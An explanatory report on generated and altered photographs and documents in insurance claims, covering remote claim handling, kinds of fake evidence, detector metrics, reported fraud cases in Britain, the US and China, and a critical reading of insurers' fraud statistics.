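# Generated and Altered Photographs in Insurance Claims

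## How claim photographs are used and faked

A claim photograph is a picture that a policyholder sends to an insurer as evidence of a loss, such as a dented door, a soaked ceiling or a cracked phone. Receipts and invoices, which also mostly arrive as images, are evidence of prices. Insurers settle many small claims from these images without inspecting the damage in person. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a law firm's briefing, compares this to banks accepting pictures of cheques and employers refunding expenses from pictures of receipts. Generative AI, software that produces new text or pictures on request, has made such images easy to invent or alter.

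### A small motor claim, from report to payment

Suppose a driver cracks a rear bumper and phones the insurer. Insurers call this the first notification of loss. The driver often then receives a text message. Laird Assessors, a British firm that assesses damaged vehicles for insurers, sends a link to a web page that asks for pictures of the car, its damage and its identifiers. *An Anti-fraud System for Car Insurance Claim Based on Visual Evidence* (Li, Shen and Dong, 2018) describes the usual set as close views of the damage and a wider view of the whole car and its number plate. The close views show how bad the damage is, and the wider view links it to the insured car.

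Software usually screens the photos first. CCC's *Quick Estimate*, a product page from a large American supplier of claims software, describes a program that finds the damage in a single photo, predicts whether the car is repairable or a total loss, and recommends a method of inspection under the insurer's own rules. At Laird, software and engineers both sort the cars, and one category is "needs further investigation". According to InsuranceNewsNet's *How technology is changing personal injury auto claims*, some systems score a claim for complexity, likely cost and the chance of a lawsuit before an adjuster, the person who assesses claims for the insurer, has opened the file. The cracked bumper would go through the fast channel. CCC's software then fills in lines of the repair estimate from the photos, and a human estimator makes the final decision.

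Some other insurers involve people less. In 2020 Ageas announced that it was the first British insurer to have AI assess car damage and write the estimate from end to end. *Delivering outstanding customer services through touchless claims*, a case study by Ageas's supplier, Tractable, reports that the Spanish insurer Admiral Seguros handled 12,000 claims this way in 2021. It says that 90% of the estimates involved no human appraiser and that 98% of qualifying claims took less than 15 minutes. These are the vendor's own figures, and the 98% excludes any claims the system turned away.

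Invoices come in later, if at all. When a garage in the insurer's network repairs the bumper, it bills the insurer, and a mechanic has seen the car. A driver who takes cash or chooses another garage uploads a quote or an invoice, perhaps with a receipt for towing. The final bill often exceeds the first estimate for innocent reasons, so a higher bill is weak evidence of fraud. CCC data reported in Claims Journal (2020) showed that roughly 40% of first estimates needed a supplement whether or not they came from photos, though repairers complain that photos miss damage beneath the surface.

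Autobody News' *Shops Writing Larger Percentage of Initial Estimates for Direct Repair Claims*, again using CCC's data, put photo estimates at under 1% of US claims in 2016 and 25.6% in 2024. Insurers' own adjusters wrote more than 40% of first estimates in 2017 and 18% in the first nine months of 2024. The growth in photo estimates had slowed by 2025, when photos accounted for 26.4% of inspections on repairable cars and garages in insurers' networks accounted for 46.7%, according to Claims Journal (2026). These shares cover only how the estimate began. The number of claims that insurers paid without anyone ever seeing the car must be lower, since many of the photographed cars went on to a garage.

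### Why insurers pay without an inspection

Insurers assess claims from photographs mainly to save money. Li and colleagues wrote in 2018 that handling every scratch and dent by hand slowed insurers down and raised their staffing costs, so manual work made sense only above a certain claim value. Some insurers set that value in advance. CamCom, which supplies damage-recognition software to the Indian insurer Bajaj Allianz, describes a system, in use since February 2019, that settles motor claims under 50,000 rupees without waiting for a surveyor.

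A little arithmetic shows why a threshold is reasonable. Say a visit costs £80, the average claim is £600, and a visit exposes every fake and saves the whole payment. Visiting every claim then pays for itself only if more than 80/600 of the claims, about 13%, are fake. For claims of £6,000 the break-even share is 1.3%. If the typical fraud turns a real £400 repair into a £600 one, a visit saves only £200, and the break-even share for the small claims rises to 40%. (All these sums are invented, and they ignore the people whom the prospect of a visit would deter.)

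Policyholders also expect fast service and document their own losses, while many small claims add up to a large cost for insurers, according to Insurance Business' *The small claims squeeze*. Davison (2026), in *A new fraud threat for insurers*, says insurers price a certain amount of fraud into the product and concentrate on the biggest cases to avoid alienating trusted customers. Before image generators became good, PropertyCasualty360's *Can AI overcome low-touch claims challenges?* (2023) had already warned that remote settlement might make it easier for policyholders to fabricate or exaggerate damage.

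### Six kinds of false evidence

The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly generated image | A picture produced entirely by an AI model, with no photograph of the claimed scene behind it | A driver uploads a picture of a crushed wing; no camera took it and no such collision happened |
| AI-edited image | A real photograph in which an AI tool has added, removed or changed something | A driver photographs a sound car door and has an AI tool put a dent in it |
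| Shallowfake | A real image or document altered with ordinary editing software | A claimant opens a photo of a cracked windscreen in an editing program and copies the crack to a second spot |
| Reused image | An unaltered photograph presented as evidence of a different loss, item or date | A driver sends last year's picture of a scratch that the insurer has already paid for |
| Real photograph of a staged loss | An honest picture of damage that someone caused on purpose | An owner takes a hammer to a bumper and reports a car-park collision |
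| Fabricated receipt or invoice | A document for a purchase or repair that never took place, or at a false price | A claimant submits a £900 bill from a garage that never saw the car |

The insurance press sometimes uses "shallowfake" for AI edits as well. The table excludes them from the term because the two kinds of edit require different skills and leave different traces. Fabricated documents overlap with the other kinds, since a false invoice may be wholly generated or may be a real one with a new total. They have their own row because they are used to support a price rather than to show damage.

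Reused images and photographs of staged losses have genuine pixels, so software that looks for signs of generation or alteration has nothing to find. An insurer can catch a reused image by searching its old claims. Li and colleagues distinguished a driver who claims twice for one car from a driver who uses a picture of somebody else's, and they built a search for the second case, which is harder. They photographed 92 lightly damaged cars in public car parks, several times each, then took one picture per car and looked for its match among the rest. With features of the whole car alone, the right match came first 19.6% of the time. Adding features of the scratch raised this to 56.5%. The result is early and the collection small, but it shows that the damage identifies a photograph better than the car does. For a staged loss, the evidence has to come from outside the picture, such as a witness,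 a repair history, or a dent at a different height from the bollard the car supposedly hit.

AI edits can also remove details from a photograph. *The new face of insurance fraud?*, which Hall wrote for the fraud-software vendor SAS, lists bystanders, number plates, security cameras and skid marks among the details a fraudster might erase, since an investigator could use any of them to check the story. Hall thinks real photographs with exaggerated damage are among the hardest fakes for claims handlers to spot, because so much of the picture is true.

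### Invention, exaggeration and harmless edits

The same edit can serve different kinds of deception. Adding a dent to a photograph of a car door invents a loss if the door was undamaged, and exaggerates one if the door was already scratched. Debevoise illustrates exaggeration with photographs of minor car damage and minor water damage, each beside a version in which AI has made the damage look worse. When a loss is invented, the whole payment is at stake. When it is exaggerated, strictly speaking only the excess is, though jurisdictions differ on whether the claimant also forfeits the valid part. A claimant can also fake evidence of a real loss, as when a driver pays for a tow, loses the receipt and makes a new one for the same amount. English lawyers call this a collateral lie.

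Most edits to photographs are innocent. People crop out a child, or brighten a picture they took at night. *Instruction-based Image Editing* (Zang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the technology, separates operations on objects (adding, removing or replacing one, changing its colour or texture, or rewriting text) from operations on the whole image, such as changing its tone, and from repairs, such as removing blur. Fakes that matter to an insurer are mostly object operations, while harmless edits are mostly of the other two kinds.

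This boundary doesn't always separate harmless edits from harmful ones, though. In the survey, a change of tone can include a change of weather or season, which would make a photograph useless as evidence in a storm claim. Covering a neighbour's number plate counts as altering an object, though it harms nobody. A more useful test is whether the edit would change a claims handler's view of what broke, how badly, when and where, and what it will cost to put right.

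### From editing software to typed instructions

For decades, altering a photograph convincingly took practice with a program such as Adobe Photoshop. A survey by Zang and colleagues traces how AI made this easier. Early AI editors used generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes pictures and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. These editors worked in narrow domains and mostly made coarse changes. Diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into a picture step by step, gave finer control and let users steer the result with a written description. Later systems added models that build an image piece by piece and follow language more closely. The result is instruction-based editing, which the survey defines as taking a source image and a written instruction and returning an edited image.

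Such a model has to learn what to leave alone as well as what to change, so researchers train it on pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. To teach it to add a cup to a table, they commonly start with a picture that has the cup, erase the cup with software, and use the edited picture as the "before" and the original as the "after". They also discard pairs in which areas outside the edit have changed. The remaining pairs train the model to copy most of a scene and alter one part of it.

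The research came first, and the turning point for ordinary users came in 2025. On 26 August, Google released the model nicknamed Nano Banana. Fortin, Vernade and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, our state-of-the-art image model*, gave innocent examples of "precise local edits with natural language", such as blurring a background or removing a stain from a T-shirt. Developers paid about four US cents an image. Raisinghani (2026), in *Nano Banana 2*, called the model "a viral sensation", and Google released new versions in November 2025 and February 2026. In *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025), dated 16 December, OpenAI promised edits that changed only what the user asked for and kept lighting and composition consistent. It released a later version, Images 2.5, to all ChatGPT users on 8 September 2026. In *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), OpenAI reported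 that its image models were producing more than 3 billion pictures a week.

Someone who generates a whole scene for the bumper claim has to get the car right, down to the plate and the wheel trims. That difficulty used to protect the insurer, but editing a real photograph of the claimant's car on their drive removes it. The wide picture still matches the policy, and the details that identify the car don't help the insurer judge whether the dent is real.

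Editing models sometimes change parts of a photograph that the user did not ask them to change. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a model that moved an elephant and beautified a person when the instruction called for neither. Makers present each release as an improvement on this point, and so concede that the previous one fell short. Gangwar (2026), in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text*, reported in November that Google's photo editor had become less likely to make edits nobody had requested. Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) lends the trend some outside support, finding OpenAI's September model much better than its predecessor at preserving the likeness of people and pets. The testers were not trying to fool a claims handler, though, and car bodywork may be easier or harder to preserve.

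### How to measure a detector

A detector is software that scores how likely an image is to be generated or altered. Its user picks a threshold and flags every image that scores above it. Suppose 100 images arrive, 10 of them fake, and the detector sorts them like this:

| | Flagged as fake | Passed as genuine | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fake images | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Genuine images | 9 | 81 | 90 |
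| All images | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Suppose a detector checks 100 images, 10 of them fake, and flags 8 of the fake images and 9 of the genuine ones. Its detection rate, the share of fake images it flags, is 80%. Its false alarm rate, the share of genuine images it flags, is 10% (9 of 90). Both measures apply equally to a person who sorts images by eye. The base rate, the share of all the images that are fake, is 10% (10 of 100). A laboratory chooses the base rate when it assembles a test, but an insurer has to estimate its own.

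Accuracy, the share of all images that a detector classifies correctly, can mislead when fakes are rare. This detector classifies about 89 of every 100 images correctly, but a program that labelled every image genuine would get about 90 right.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Li and colleagues found a similar trade-off in the part of their system that located damage in photographs. At the loosest setting they reported, one variant found 79% of the damage, but only 14% of the places it marked were damaged. At the strictest, it found 18% of the damage, and 86% of its marks were correct.

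The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine image. The 100 images above make 10 × 90 = 900 pairs of one fake and one genuine image, and if the fake scores higher in 810 of them, the AUC is 0.9. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC does not depend on the base rate, so it is useful for comparing detectors. But two detectors with the same AUC can catch very different shares of fakes when an insurer requires a particular false alarm rate, such as 1%.

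## Reported cases

Insurers rarely publish claim files, so most of what the public knows about faked claim photographs comes from press releases, interviews and court reports. Many of the detailed examples are British. Insurers usually describe how the fraud was done but often leave out the sum involved or how the fake was discovered. Court reports give much more detail, but most of the insurance frauds in them predate today's image editors.

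### A van, a Mercedes and a flooded kitchen

Fraudsters copied a picture of a British tradesman's van from his business's social media page, added a crack to the front bumper and claimed in his name for an accident that never happened. They also sent a false repair invoice for about £1,000. The insurer, LV=, part of the Allianz group, became suspicious of the claim, and its fraud team found the same picture online with the bumper intact. Allianz UK (2026) retold the case in June, along with several others, in a warning to drivers about posting pictures of their cars.

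In one case reported by Allianz UK, a fraudster staged an accident with a Mercedes that looked very similar to one being sold online, and used AI to change the number plate in the picture. Investigators worked out that the cars were different models and that the incident was fake. Allianz UK did not say how much was claimed. Because the reported edit was to the plate, examining only the damage might have revealed nothing wrong.

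The kitchen claim was much larger, at £80,000. The claimant reported a leak from a pipe and sent a photo of a kitchen with the whole floor under water. According to Allianz, staff first found that the repair invoices were fake and that the property had already needed major renovation. Further analysis of the photo then revealed ripples that looked inconsistent and reflections that did not match the cabinets. Investigators concluded that the kitchen had never flooded. Allianz did not specify whether the claimant had generated the whole scene or added water to a real photograph.

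The same release describes a customer who applied for car insurance using an AI-generated photo of a driving licence showing a stolen identity.

### The van's changing label

Allianz had already published the van case in April 2024, in nearly the same words. At that time it attributed the crack to "photo editing" and named AI and deepfakes as further problems. PetaPixel's *Fraudsters Are Editing Photos of Damaged Vehicles to Claim Insurance* (2024) described the van image as a "shallowfake" made with phone apps or programs such as Photoshop. By June 2026, Allianz was attributing the same crack to "AI photo editing".

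Other retellings changed details of the case as well as the label. In Insurance Business' *UK brokers are not prepared for an AI fraud crisis*, the van has an "AI-generated crack". An Auto Express article on AI wrongly identified the man whose picture strangers had stolen as the fraudster. In its version, the van's driver submitted the doctored picture, and the fraud team found the original on his own profile.

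Both labels could be true. A photo-editing app may contain an AI tool, and Auto Express described the apps that way. Allianz may also have learned more after 2024, or it may have adopted the current word for any digital edit. Neither of its releases gives technical evidence. Comparing two pictures exposed the fake and proved that somebody had added a crack, but it could not show what tool they used. The safest description is a photograph altered with an unknown tool.

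If insurers relabel old shallowfakes as AI edits, the number of known AI cases rises without any new fraud. A reader who sees both releases may also think they describe two different vans.

### Watches, luggage and written-off cars

Admiral's *The White Lie Effect*, a press release from another British insurer, lists five recent submissions under the heading of "AI-doctored or digitally altered" claims:

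- a designer watch that an AI filter had made to look damaged
- one damaged car submitted twice, the second time with a different number plate
- damage to the rear of a vehicle, added in Photoshop
- damage to designer shoes, also added in Photoshop
- photos of damaged luggage from the internet

Only the watch photo is explicitly identified as an AI edit. The photos of the rear damage and the shoes could have been edited with or without AI, since Photoshop also has AI tools. The luggage photos are reused images, if nobody altered them.

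The BBC's *Fake damage and imaginary watches*, based on documents from Admiral, adds a picture of a gold and diamond watch that never existed. This seems to be a second watch, and the picture would count as wholly generated. The BBC also reported that AI had been used to exaggerate damage to the back of a car. This is probably the same rear damage that Admiral, in its own list, attributed to Photoshop.

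Admiral did not give sums for the five cases or explain how its staff had caught them. It said only in general terms that evidence from social media had disproved some claims for designer goods. It gave more detail about a conventional fraud, in which somebody claimed for injuries to themselves and their mother after a minor collision with an Admiral customer, but dashcam footage showed that nobody had been in the car.

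Shaw (2024), in *Insurers warn about fake and manipulated images being used in claims*, reported another watch case, in which Aviva received a theft claim for a watch worth more than £20,000. An investigator was suspicious of the picture and found an image online of an identical watch showing the same time to the second. Aviva declined the claim. Nothing in the story involves AI or photo editing.

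Zurich's *Insurance must prepare for a rise in deepfake AI fraud* (2024) describes a pattern of fraud but no individual claim. Scott Clayton, Zurich's head of fraud, said that fraudsters were finding pictures of written-off cars on salvage agents' websites and changing the registration number in the picture. They then claimed for a total loss on the car with the new number. The damage in the photograph is real, so it looks right to a claims handler. A total loss also pays more than a claim for a cracked bumper, because the insurer owes the value of the whole car, and Clayton said the cars were often expensive.

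Clayton said that Zurich was also receiving entirely fabricated repair invoices, engineers' reports and estimates. He attributed these to deepfake technology, although a fake invoice can be made with an ordinary word processor. He did not know whether one gang was targeting Zurich or many groups were copying a method. He also acknowledged that the insurer did not know the full extent of the fraud and lacked the hard evidence needed for a criminal investigation.

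### Convictions in Britain

No conviction reported so far in English or Chinese appears to rest on an AI-made or AI-edited photograph in an insurance claim. The closest British case involved real photographs of someone else's car, and AI came up only as an excuse.

Jack Higgins, from Bradford, took out a policy in January 2019 that covered hire cars abroad. The next month he claimed to have swerved to avoid an animal in California and driven a rented Range Rover into a wall. He sent photos of the damaged car, papers from the hire company and the Los Angeles police, a state collision form and bank statements. He also rang the insurer ten times to chase payment. According to Insurance Edge's *Crash For Cash Wannabe Gets 2 Years Suspended* (2025), the insurer settled in March and paid him £59,987.

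In August an acquaintance phoned the insurer to report that Higgins had been in Britain at the time. The insurer then checked and found no record of his entering the United States, and the hire company did not exist. Police traced the photos to a vehicle auction website. The highway patrol, not the Los Angeles police, would have handled a crash on that road. The collision form was the wrong one for a state freeway and had never been filed. The bank confirmed that the statements were forgeries. The documents had been produced on Higgins' laptop.

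A voice analysis gave strong evidence that Higgins had made the ten calls. In 2022 he suggested to the police that somebody had used deepfake technology to make them. Officers replied that real-time voice fakes of that quality did not exist in 2019, and he answered that the person framing him could have invented the technology or found it on the dark web. A second analysis found no support for this. He pleaded guilty, repaid the money and received a suspended two-year sentence in April 2025. *'It was deepfakes setting me up' claims insurance scammer* (Araullo, 2025) also traced the whole investigation to the acquaintance's call.

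More than six years passed between the claim and the sentence, and other recent British cases also took years. Insurance Edge's *Classic Car Fraudster Sentenced on Six Fake Claims* (2025) covers a man named Phipps, who insured classic cars with Aviva and soon reported them stolen, making six claims between February 2019 and March 2020. Insurance Times reported that Aviva was the first to detect the false claims and the fake and tampered documents behind them, and that a court gave Phipps a 23-month suspended sentence in August 2025. Insurance Edge's *Jail Time For Insurance Fraudster Who Claimed 300K* (2026) describes Daniel Thomas, who used false identities and fabricated documents to claim more than £300,000 for invented medical emergencies abroad. His claims ended in February 2022, and a court jailed him for four and a half years in September 2026.

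In these three cases, sentencing came between about four and a half and just over six years after the last false claim. At the same pace, someone who used Google's new editing model on a claim in August 2025 would be sentenced in a British court in 2030 or 2031. The lack of convictions is therefore weak evidence of how often such fraud happens now.

Many cases will never reach court. Debevoise noted that American insurers often pay the undisputed part of an inflated claim when they cannot definitively prove fraud, and that they consider referring someone to the police when that person makes repeated and clearly fraudulent claims. A person who adds one dent to one photo would usually lose the payment but not be reported to the police.

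### Cases in the United States and China

The closest prosecution in the United States involved fake documents rather than photographs. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fraud tourists plead guilty to Minneapolis Medicaid fraud* (2026), two men from Pennsylvania admitted defrauding a housing programme in Minnesota of about $3.5 million. When insurance companies questioned them, they used AI to create fake records. These were the first charges in Minnesota for using AI to defraud a health care programme. Older kinds of forgery also continue. In August 2026, WSB-TV's *Atlanta man accused of using fake bank statements* (2026) reported that a man had been charged with insurance fraud and forgery over an $18,000 burglary claim, which he had allegedly supported with a fake bank statement.

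Chinese courts have punished people for using AI-made images to obtain money, though the victims in the reported cases were restaurants and online sellers, not insurers. A man named Yang ate at restaurants in Shanghai, claimed that the food had made him ill and threatened the owners with complaints and bad reviews. *当 AI 让造假门槛变低 我们还能分辨真假吗？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 看看新闻, lists his AI-made evidence: a diagnosis, medical records, electronic invoices and photos of vomit. He obtained 2,500 yuan and tried to get over 7,000 more.

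Checks against outside facts exposed Yang's forgeries. 央视新闻's *顾客用AI伪造诊断证明“碰瓷”商家 法院判了* (2026), from the news service of China's state television, reports that the manager of a barbecue restaurant paid him 2,000 yuan and later spoke to another restaurant's manager, who had encountered the same scheme. Police contacted other diners from that day, and none had fallen ill. The medical papers gave bacteria in undercooked beef as the cause, which officers thought no doctor would write. The invoice bore a stamp that the hospital does not use, and the hospital had no record of him. The court convicted him of extortion, gave him a suspended sentence of four months' detention and fined him 2,000 yuan. He had begun only in November 2025, so a small case with a confession can move much faster than the British ones.

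The second conviction is closer to a false insurance claim, because the photographs showed damage to goods. 徐 (2026), in *AI修图骗退款获刑*, reported that a man in Hunan province bought fruit online, used AI to make it look rotten in photos, and collected refunds from platforms that did not ask for the goods back. He then sold the undamaged fruit. He took more than 16,000 yuan in four months, and for a while people in his county could not buy durians or cherries, presumably because sellers had stopped delivering there. The court sent him to prison for a year. He already had a fraud conviction from 2024. 购机风向标 (2026), in *AI伪造烂果仅退款诈骗获刑一年*, called it the first public case in China to treat AI-faked rotten fruit as a crime.

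A landlord in Hubei province gave a court AI-made photos of water and electricity meters in a civil dispute over a lease. According to 川观新闻's *原告在庭审中出示证据，右下角却显示AI生成？* (2026), the photos still had a label in the lower right corner marking them as AI-generated. The judge noticed the label, and the court admonished the landlord.

The largest of the Chinese cases did involve insurers, and its images were real. 赵 and 魏 (2026), in *多起“骨折”理赔连裂缝都一样*, described a ring of 16 people in Beijing who arranged minor collisions with pedestrians and cyclists on quiet roads. The scans submitted for the injured all showed fractured tailbones with identical cracks. At the hospital, somebody else had taken the patient's place in the scanner. The insurer PICC's anti-fraud system flagged the first unusual claims in April 2026, and a wider search found 20 across six insurers, worth more than 300,000 yuan. Police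 then saw the same man at several of the accidents in street footage.

*В России появилась новая схема автомобильного мошенничества с использованием ИИ*, an article in the Russian motoring magazine За рулем, warns that fraudsters in Russia use AI to falsify motor claims. Courts in continental Europe, Australia, Japan or South Korea may well have decided cases that the English and Chinese press did not cover.

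### The Airbnb dispute

In most of these cases, the victim is an insurer or a business. In a 2025 Airbnb dispute, however, the alleged victim was a guest, who faced a bill of more than £12,000 for damage to a flat in New York. The evidence was a set of photographs that the guest said had been manipulated. Airbnb apologised and refunded nearly £4,300.

Two articles from the software vendor SAS differ on what Airbnb established. In one, Hall wrote that Airbnb had found the images to be manipulated. The other, *AI can create fake rental damage*, attributes the claim of manipulation to the guest. This more cautious account is the better one to rely on, because SAS uses the story to show why customers need its software. The refund shows that Airbnb did not stand by the charge, but it does not prove that anyone used AI.

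The guest was in a weaker position than an insurer, which can send someone to look at the car if it doubts a picture. A guest who has left a flat cannot go back to photograph the table. Drivers face a similar problem when the other party to a collision sends in pictures of damage. Allianz UK advises them to photograph the damage and the location at the scene, and to note how many passengers are in the other car, so that nobody can exaggerate later.

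### What exposed the fakes

The table covers eight of these cases. It leaves out the images from Admiral's list and Zurich's written-off cars because neither insurer explained how it caught them, and the Airbnb photographs because accounts of them differ.

| Case | False evidence | Sum | What exposed it | Kind of exposure |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Tradesman's van | Crack added to a photo; false invoice | About £1,000 | The same photo, without the crack, on social media | Online original |
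| Mercedes | Number plate changed on a photo of another car | Not given | The car was a different model | Contradiction |
| Flooded kitchen | Photo of a flood; false invoices | £80,000 | False invoices and a house already in disrepair; then odd ripples and reflections | Contradiction, then visible flaws |
| Stolen watch | Picture matching one on the internet | Over £20,000 | An identical watch online, showing the same second | Online original |
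| Range Rover in California | Photos from an auction site; forged papers | £59,987, paid | A phone call from an acquaintance; then travel records | Tip-off, then contradiction |
| Beijing fractures | Scans of a substitute patient | Over 300,000 yuan | The insurer's system flagged unusual claims; staff found identical fractures | Software, then contradiction |
| Shanghai restaurants | AI-made medical papers and photos | 2,500 yuan, paid | Two managers compared notes; the hospital had no record | Contradiction |
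| Hubei meters | AI-made photos of meters | Not given | A visible label reading "AI generated" | Visible flaw |

Information from outside the picture decided most of the eight cases. In five, including the kitchen case, somebody compared the evidence with a record, a document, another claim or the car itself. In the other two insurance cases, investigators found the picture on the internet. A visible flaw decided only the Hubei case, where text printed in the picture revealed that it was fake. The only software that succeeded was a system that picked out suspicious claims, and the published account does not report that it found signs of AI in an image.

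These cases are not evidence that detectors are useless. Insurers have a good reason not to discuss software that works, because describing it would help other fraudsters. A contradiction is also easier to explain to a journalist than a detector's score. In the kitchen case, Allianz did not say whether a person or a program had analysed the photo.

### Fakes that nobody caught

Every fake in the table eventually failed. Fakes that succeeded are in the insurers' files as genuine losses, and they probably differ from the ones that insurers caught. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an insurer receives 60 crude fakes and 40 good ones, and catches half of the crude ones and a tenth of the good ones. It then knows about 30 crude fakes and 4 good ones, so crude fakes are 88% of the fakes it knows about but only 60% of those it received. Admiral describes a lot of the manipulated images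 it sees as amateurish, which may be true of most fakes or only of the ones its staff notice.

Insurers choose which known cases to publicise. A case with before-and-after pictures suits a news outlet, and PetaPixel published one. Insurers also want to deter customers from fraud, and some press releases promote a product or service too. Allianz first told the van story in a release that also announced a partnership with Clearspeed, which analyses voices for signs of fraud. Lawyers and vendors who want a vivid picture often make their own, as Debevoise did for its briefing, which cites no actual claim. Published cases can therefore show that a kind of fake exists, but judging how common it is requires the insurers' totals and surveys.

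The Higgins case is unusual because it is a known example of a fake that worked. The insurer received photographs that were publicly available on an auction website and a police report from the wrong force, and it paid almost £60,000 within about a month. If Higgins's acquaintance had not phoned, the insurer's records would still show a holiday accident in California.

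## Fraud statistics and surveys

No insurer or trade body appears to have published a separate count of AI-made claim evidence. News articles often cite British insurers' totals of detected fraud and surveys by companies that sell anti-fraud software to show how common such evidence has become. The totals cover every kind of fraud, and the surveys record what people believe, would consider doing or remember seeing.

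### What the 2025 totals count

The widest total comes from the Association of British Insurers (ABI), the industry's trade body. *Insurance fraud hits £1.34bn as criminals target bigger payouts* (Hughes, 2026) reported that insurers detected £1.34 billion of fraud in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, although the number of fraudulent claims fell. Admiral, Allianz UK (2026) and Aviva (2026) published their own totals for 2025. *Zurich UK uncovers £109m in fraudulent claims* (Visavadia, 2026) reported a total for the 12 months to November 2026.

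| Insurer | Value | Cases | Average | What the total covers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Admiral | £86.8m (£50.9m in 2024) | Not given | – | Motor, home and travel claims |
| Allianz UK | £173.9m | Over 34,200 | About £5,100 | Fraud in claims and in policies, as money "saved" |
| Aviva | £233m | Over 18,400 | About £12,700 | Suspect claims, including Direct Line brands |
| Zurich UK | £109.3m | About 4,400 | About £25,000 | Fraudulent claims |

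Each average is the total divided by the number of cases, and Zurich's number of cases is calculated from its statement that it found a fraudulent claim every two hours. The highest average is about five times the lowest, which suggests that the insurers count different things. Allianz's total includes about £15 million of fraud by ghost brokers, who sell fake or invalid policies, and such fraud need not involve a claim. Aviva stopped more than 105,000 fraudulent applications for insurance but reported them separately from claims. Including them would have made its number of cases almost seven times as large.

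Insurers also differ in how certain they say they are. Aviva calls the claims it counts "suspect", while Admiral calls them "fraudulent". Allianz wrote that it had "identified" its cases, but *Allianz UK flags sharp rise in insurance fraud* (Recamara, 2026) describes the same cases as suspected. None of the three insurers explained how much evidence it needs before counting a claim.

A few large injury claims can be worth more than thousands of claims with doctored photographs. Allianz UK described a 2025 case in which a cyclist claimed £10 million after greatly exaggerating the injuries from a modest collision. If Allianz counted that claim in full, it made up nearly 6% of the year's total and equalled 10,000 fake bumper claims of £1,000 each. At Aviva, the value of detected liability fraud rose by 32% while the number of cases barely changed, because people were exaggerating lost earnings,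 rehabilitation costs and injuries.

Aviva's total also grew because the company bought Direct Line in July 2025. In *Fraud on the rise but fraudsters facing the consequences* (2025), Aviva put the total for the first half of 2025 at just over £60 million, or £334,000 a day. The figure for the whole year was £638,000 a day, but it included Direct Line's brands for the first time, so the two are not directly comparable. Aviva's growth rates for particular kinds of fraud exclude Direct Line and are safer to use. They include a 39% rise in the value of motor fraud and a 15% rise in home fraud.

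The growth rate also depends on the period measured. Insurance Age's *Allianz uncovers £93m in fraud in first half of 2025* reported that Allianz detected 34% more fraud in those months than in the first half of 2024. The full-year rise was only 10.5%. If both percentages refer to value and cover the same business, Allianz detected about 8% less fraud in the second half of 2025 than in the second half of 2024.

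Even the ABI's figures are not quite consistent from year to year. Recamara gives 84,400 fraudulent claims for 2023, and Insurance Times gives 98,400 for 2024, worth £1.16 billion. The number of claims therefore rose by 17%, but Insurance Times reported a rise of 12%. The later total of £1.34 billion is at least 14.6% higher than £1.16 billion, even allowing for rounding, but the reported rise was 14%. The ABI has presumably revised its older figures.

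### The missing count of AI-made evidence

The insurers describe AI-related fraud but give no figures for it. Aviva reports "a growing number" of claims with AI-generated images and manipulated documents, especially in motor insurance. Admiral receives manipulated images and fabricated documents "on a regular basis". Allianz UK wrote in June 2026 that the use of AI to alter images was increasing.

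In March, Allianz reported an 84% rise in staged accidents, in which two drivers collide on purpose, and a 61% rise in contrived accidents, in which a fraudster crashes into an innocent driver. It gave no percentage for altered images. One possible reason is that its fraud team files cases by type of claim, so a doctored photo of a staged collision is recorded as a staged collision. To count altered images, staff would also have to decide which tool somebody had used, which can be uncertain, as it was with the van with the cracked bumper.

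Without a count of claims involving AI, some reports have attributed all the fraud to it. Honest John's *AI-doctored images behind 71% surge in fraudulent insurance claims* (2026) attributes the entire rise at Admiral to AI, though Admiral itself had named exaggeration and better detection as causes. *AI-Generated Evidence Fuels Record Insurance Fraud at Aviva*, an entry in the OECD's database of harmful AI incidents that is labelled as written by AI, attributes more than £230 million of fraudulent claims to fake scenes and documents made with AI. Most of that sum must have come from other kinds of fraud, since Aviva's total also includes exaggerated injuries, inflated hire charges and staged collisions.

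### More fraud or better detection

Detected fraud equals the amount of fraud multiplied by the share that the insurer catches. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 fake claims every year. It catches 300 in the first year and, after buying better software, 500 in the second. Its detected fraud has risen by 67%, although the amount of fraud has not changed.

Admiral's 71% increase could have come about in the same way. If the true amount of fraud had stayed constant, raising the share caught from, say, 20% to 34% would have produced that increase. Admiral did not estimate how much of it came from better detection. Allianz likewise told Insurance Age that it had invested in machine learning and in proactively looking for fraud during the half-year in which its detected fraud rose by a third.

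If fakes become more convincing, an insurer catches fewer of them, and its count of detected fraud may fall even while fraud grows. The drop in the ABI's number of fraudulent claims in 2025 could therefore mean that fewer people made false claims or that more false claims went undetected.

### The history of Allianz's 300%

The most quoted statistic on doctored claim photographs dates from April 2024. In a press release about its new partnership with Clearspeed, a voice-analysis company, Allianz reported that cases in which apps had distorted real images, videos and documents had increased by 300% "from 2022 and into 2023". A footnote cites Allianz's data on contrived motor accidents from 2021 to 2022. Neither the dates nor the subject match the sentence, so Allianz may have attached the wrong note. A copy that Allianz supplied to the trade website youTalk-insurance omits the footnotes but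 keeps the note number in the text, which reads "300%2".

Shaw gave clearer dates, describing a jump between 2021-22 and 2022-23, and this is the best available reading of the figure. It covers several kinds of shallowfake, including documents and videos, at one insurer, and the period ended well before the image editors of 2025 came out. Allianz never gave the number of cases, so the 300% rise could be from 5 to 20 or from 500 to 2,000.

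Later reports left out most of these details. PetaPixel kept the dates but credited the figure to Zurich as well as Allianz. Auto Express' *AI drives major rise in car insurance fraud as criminals fake evidence* said cases had "trebled in the last year" and applied the increase to the entire industry. Eastern Western's *AI Driving Up Car Fraud With Doctored Evidence For Insurance Claims*, a page on a car dealer's website, reported a rise of up to 300% in all claims identified as fraudulent. *'Shallowfake' images fuel motor fraud*, from Australia's Insurance News, said cases had tripled "recently".

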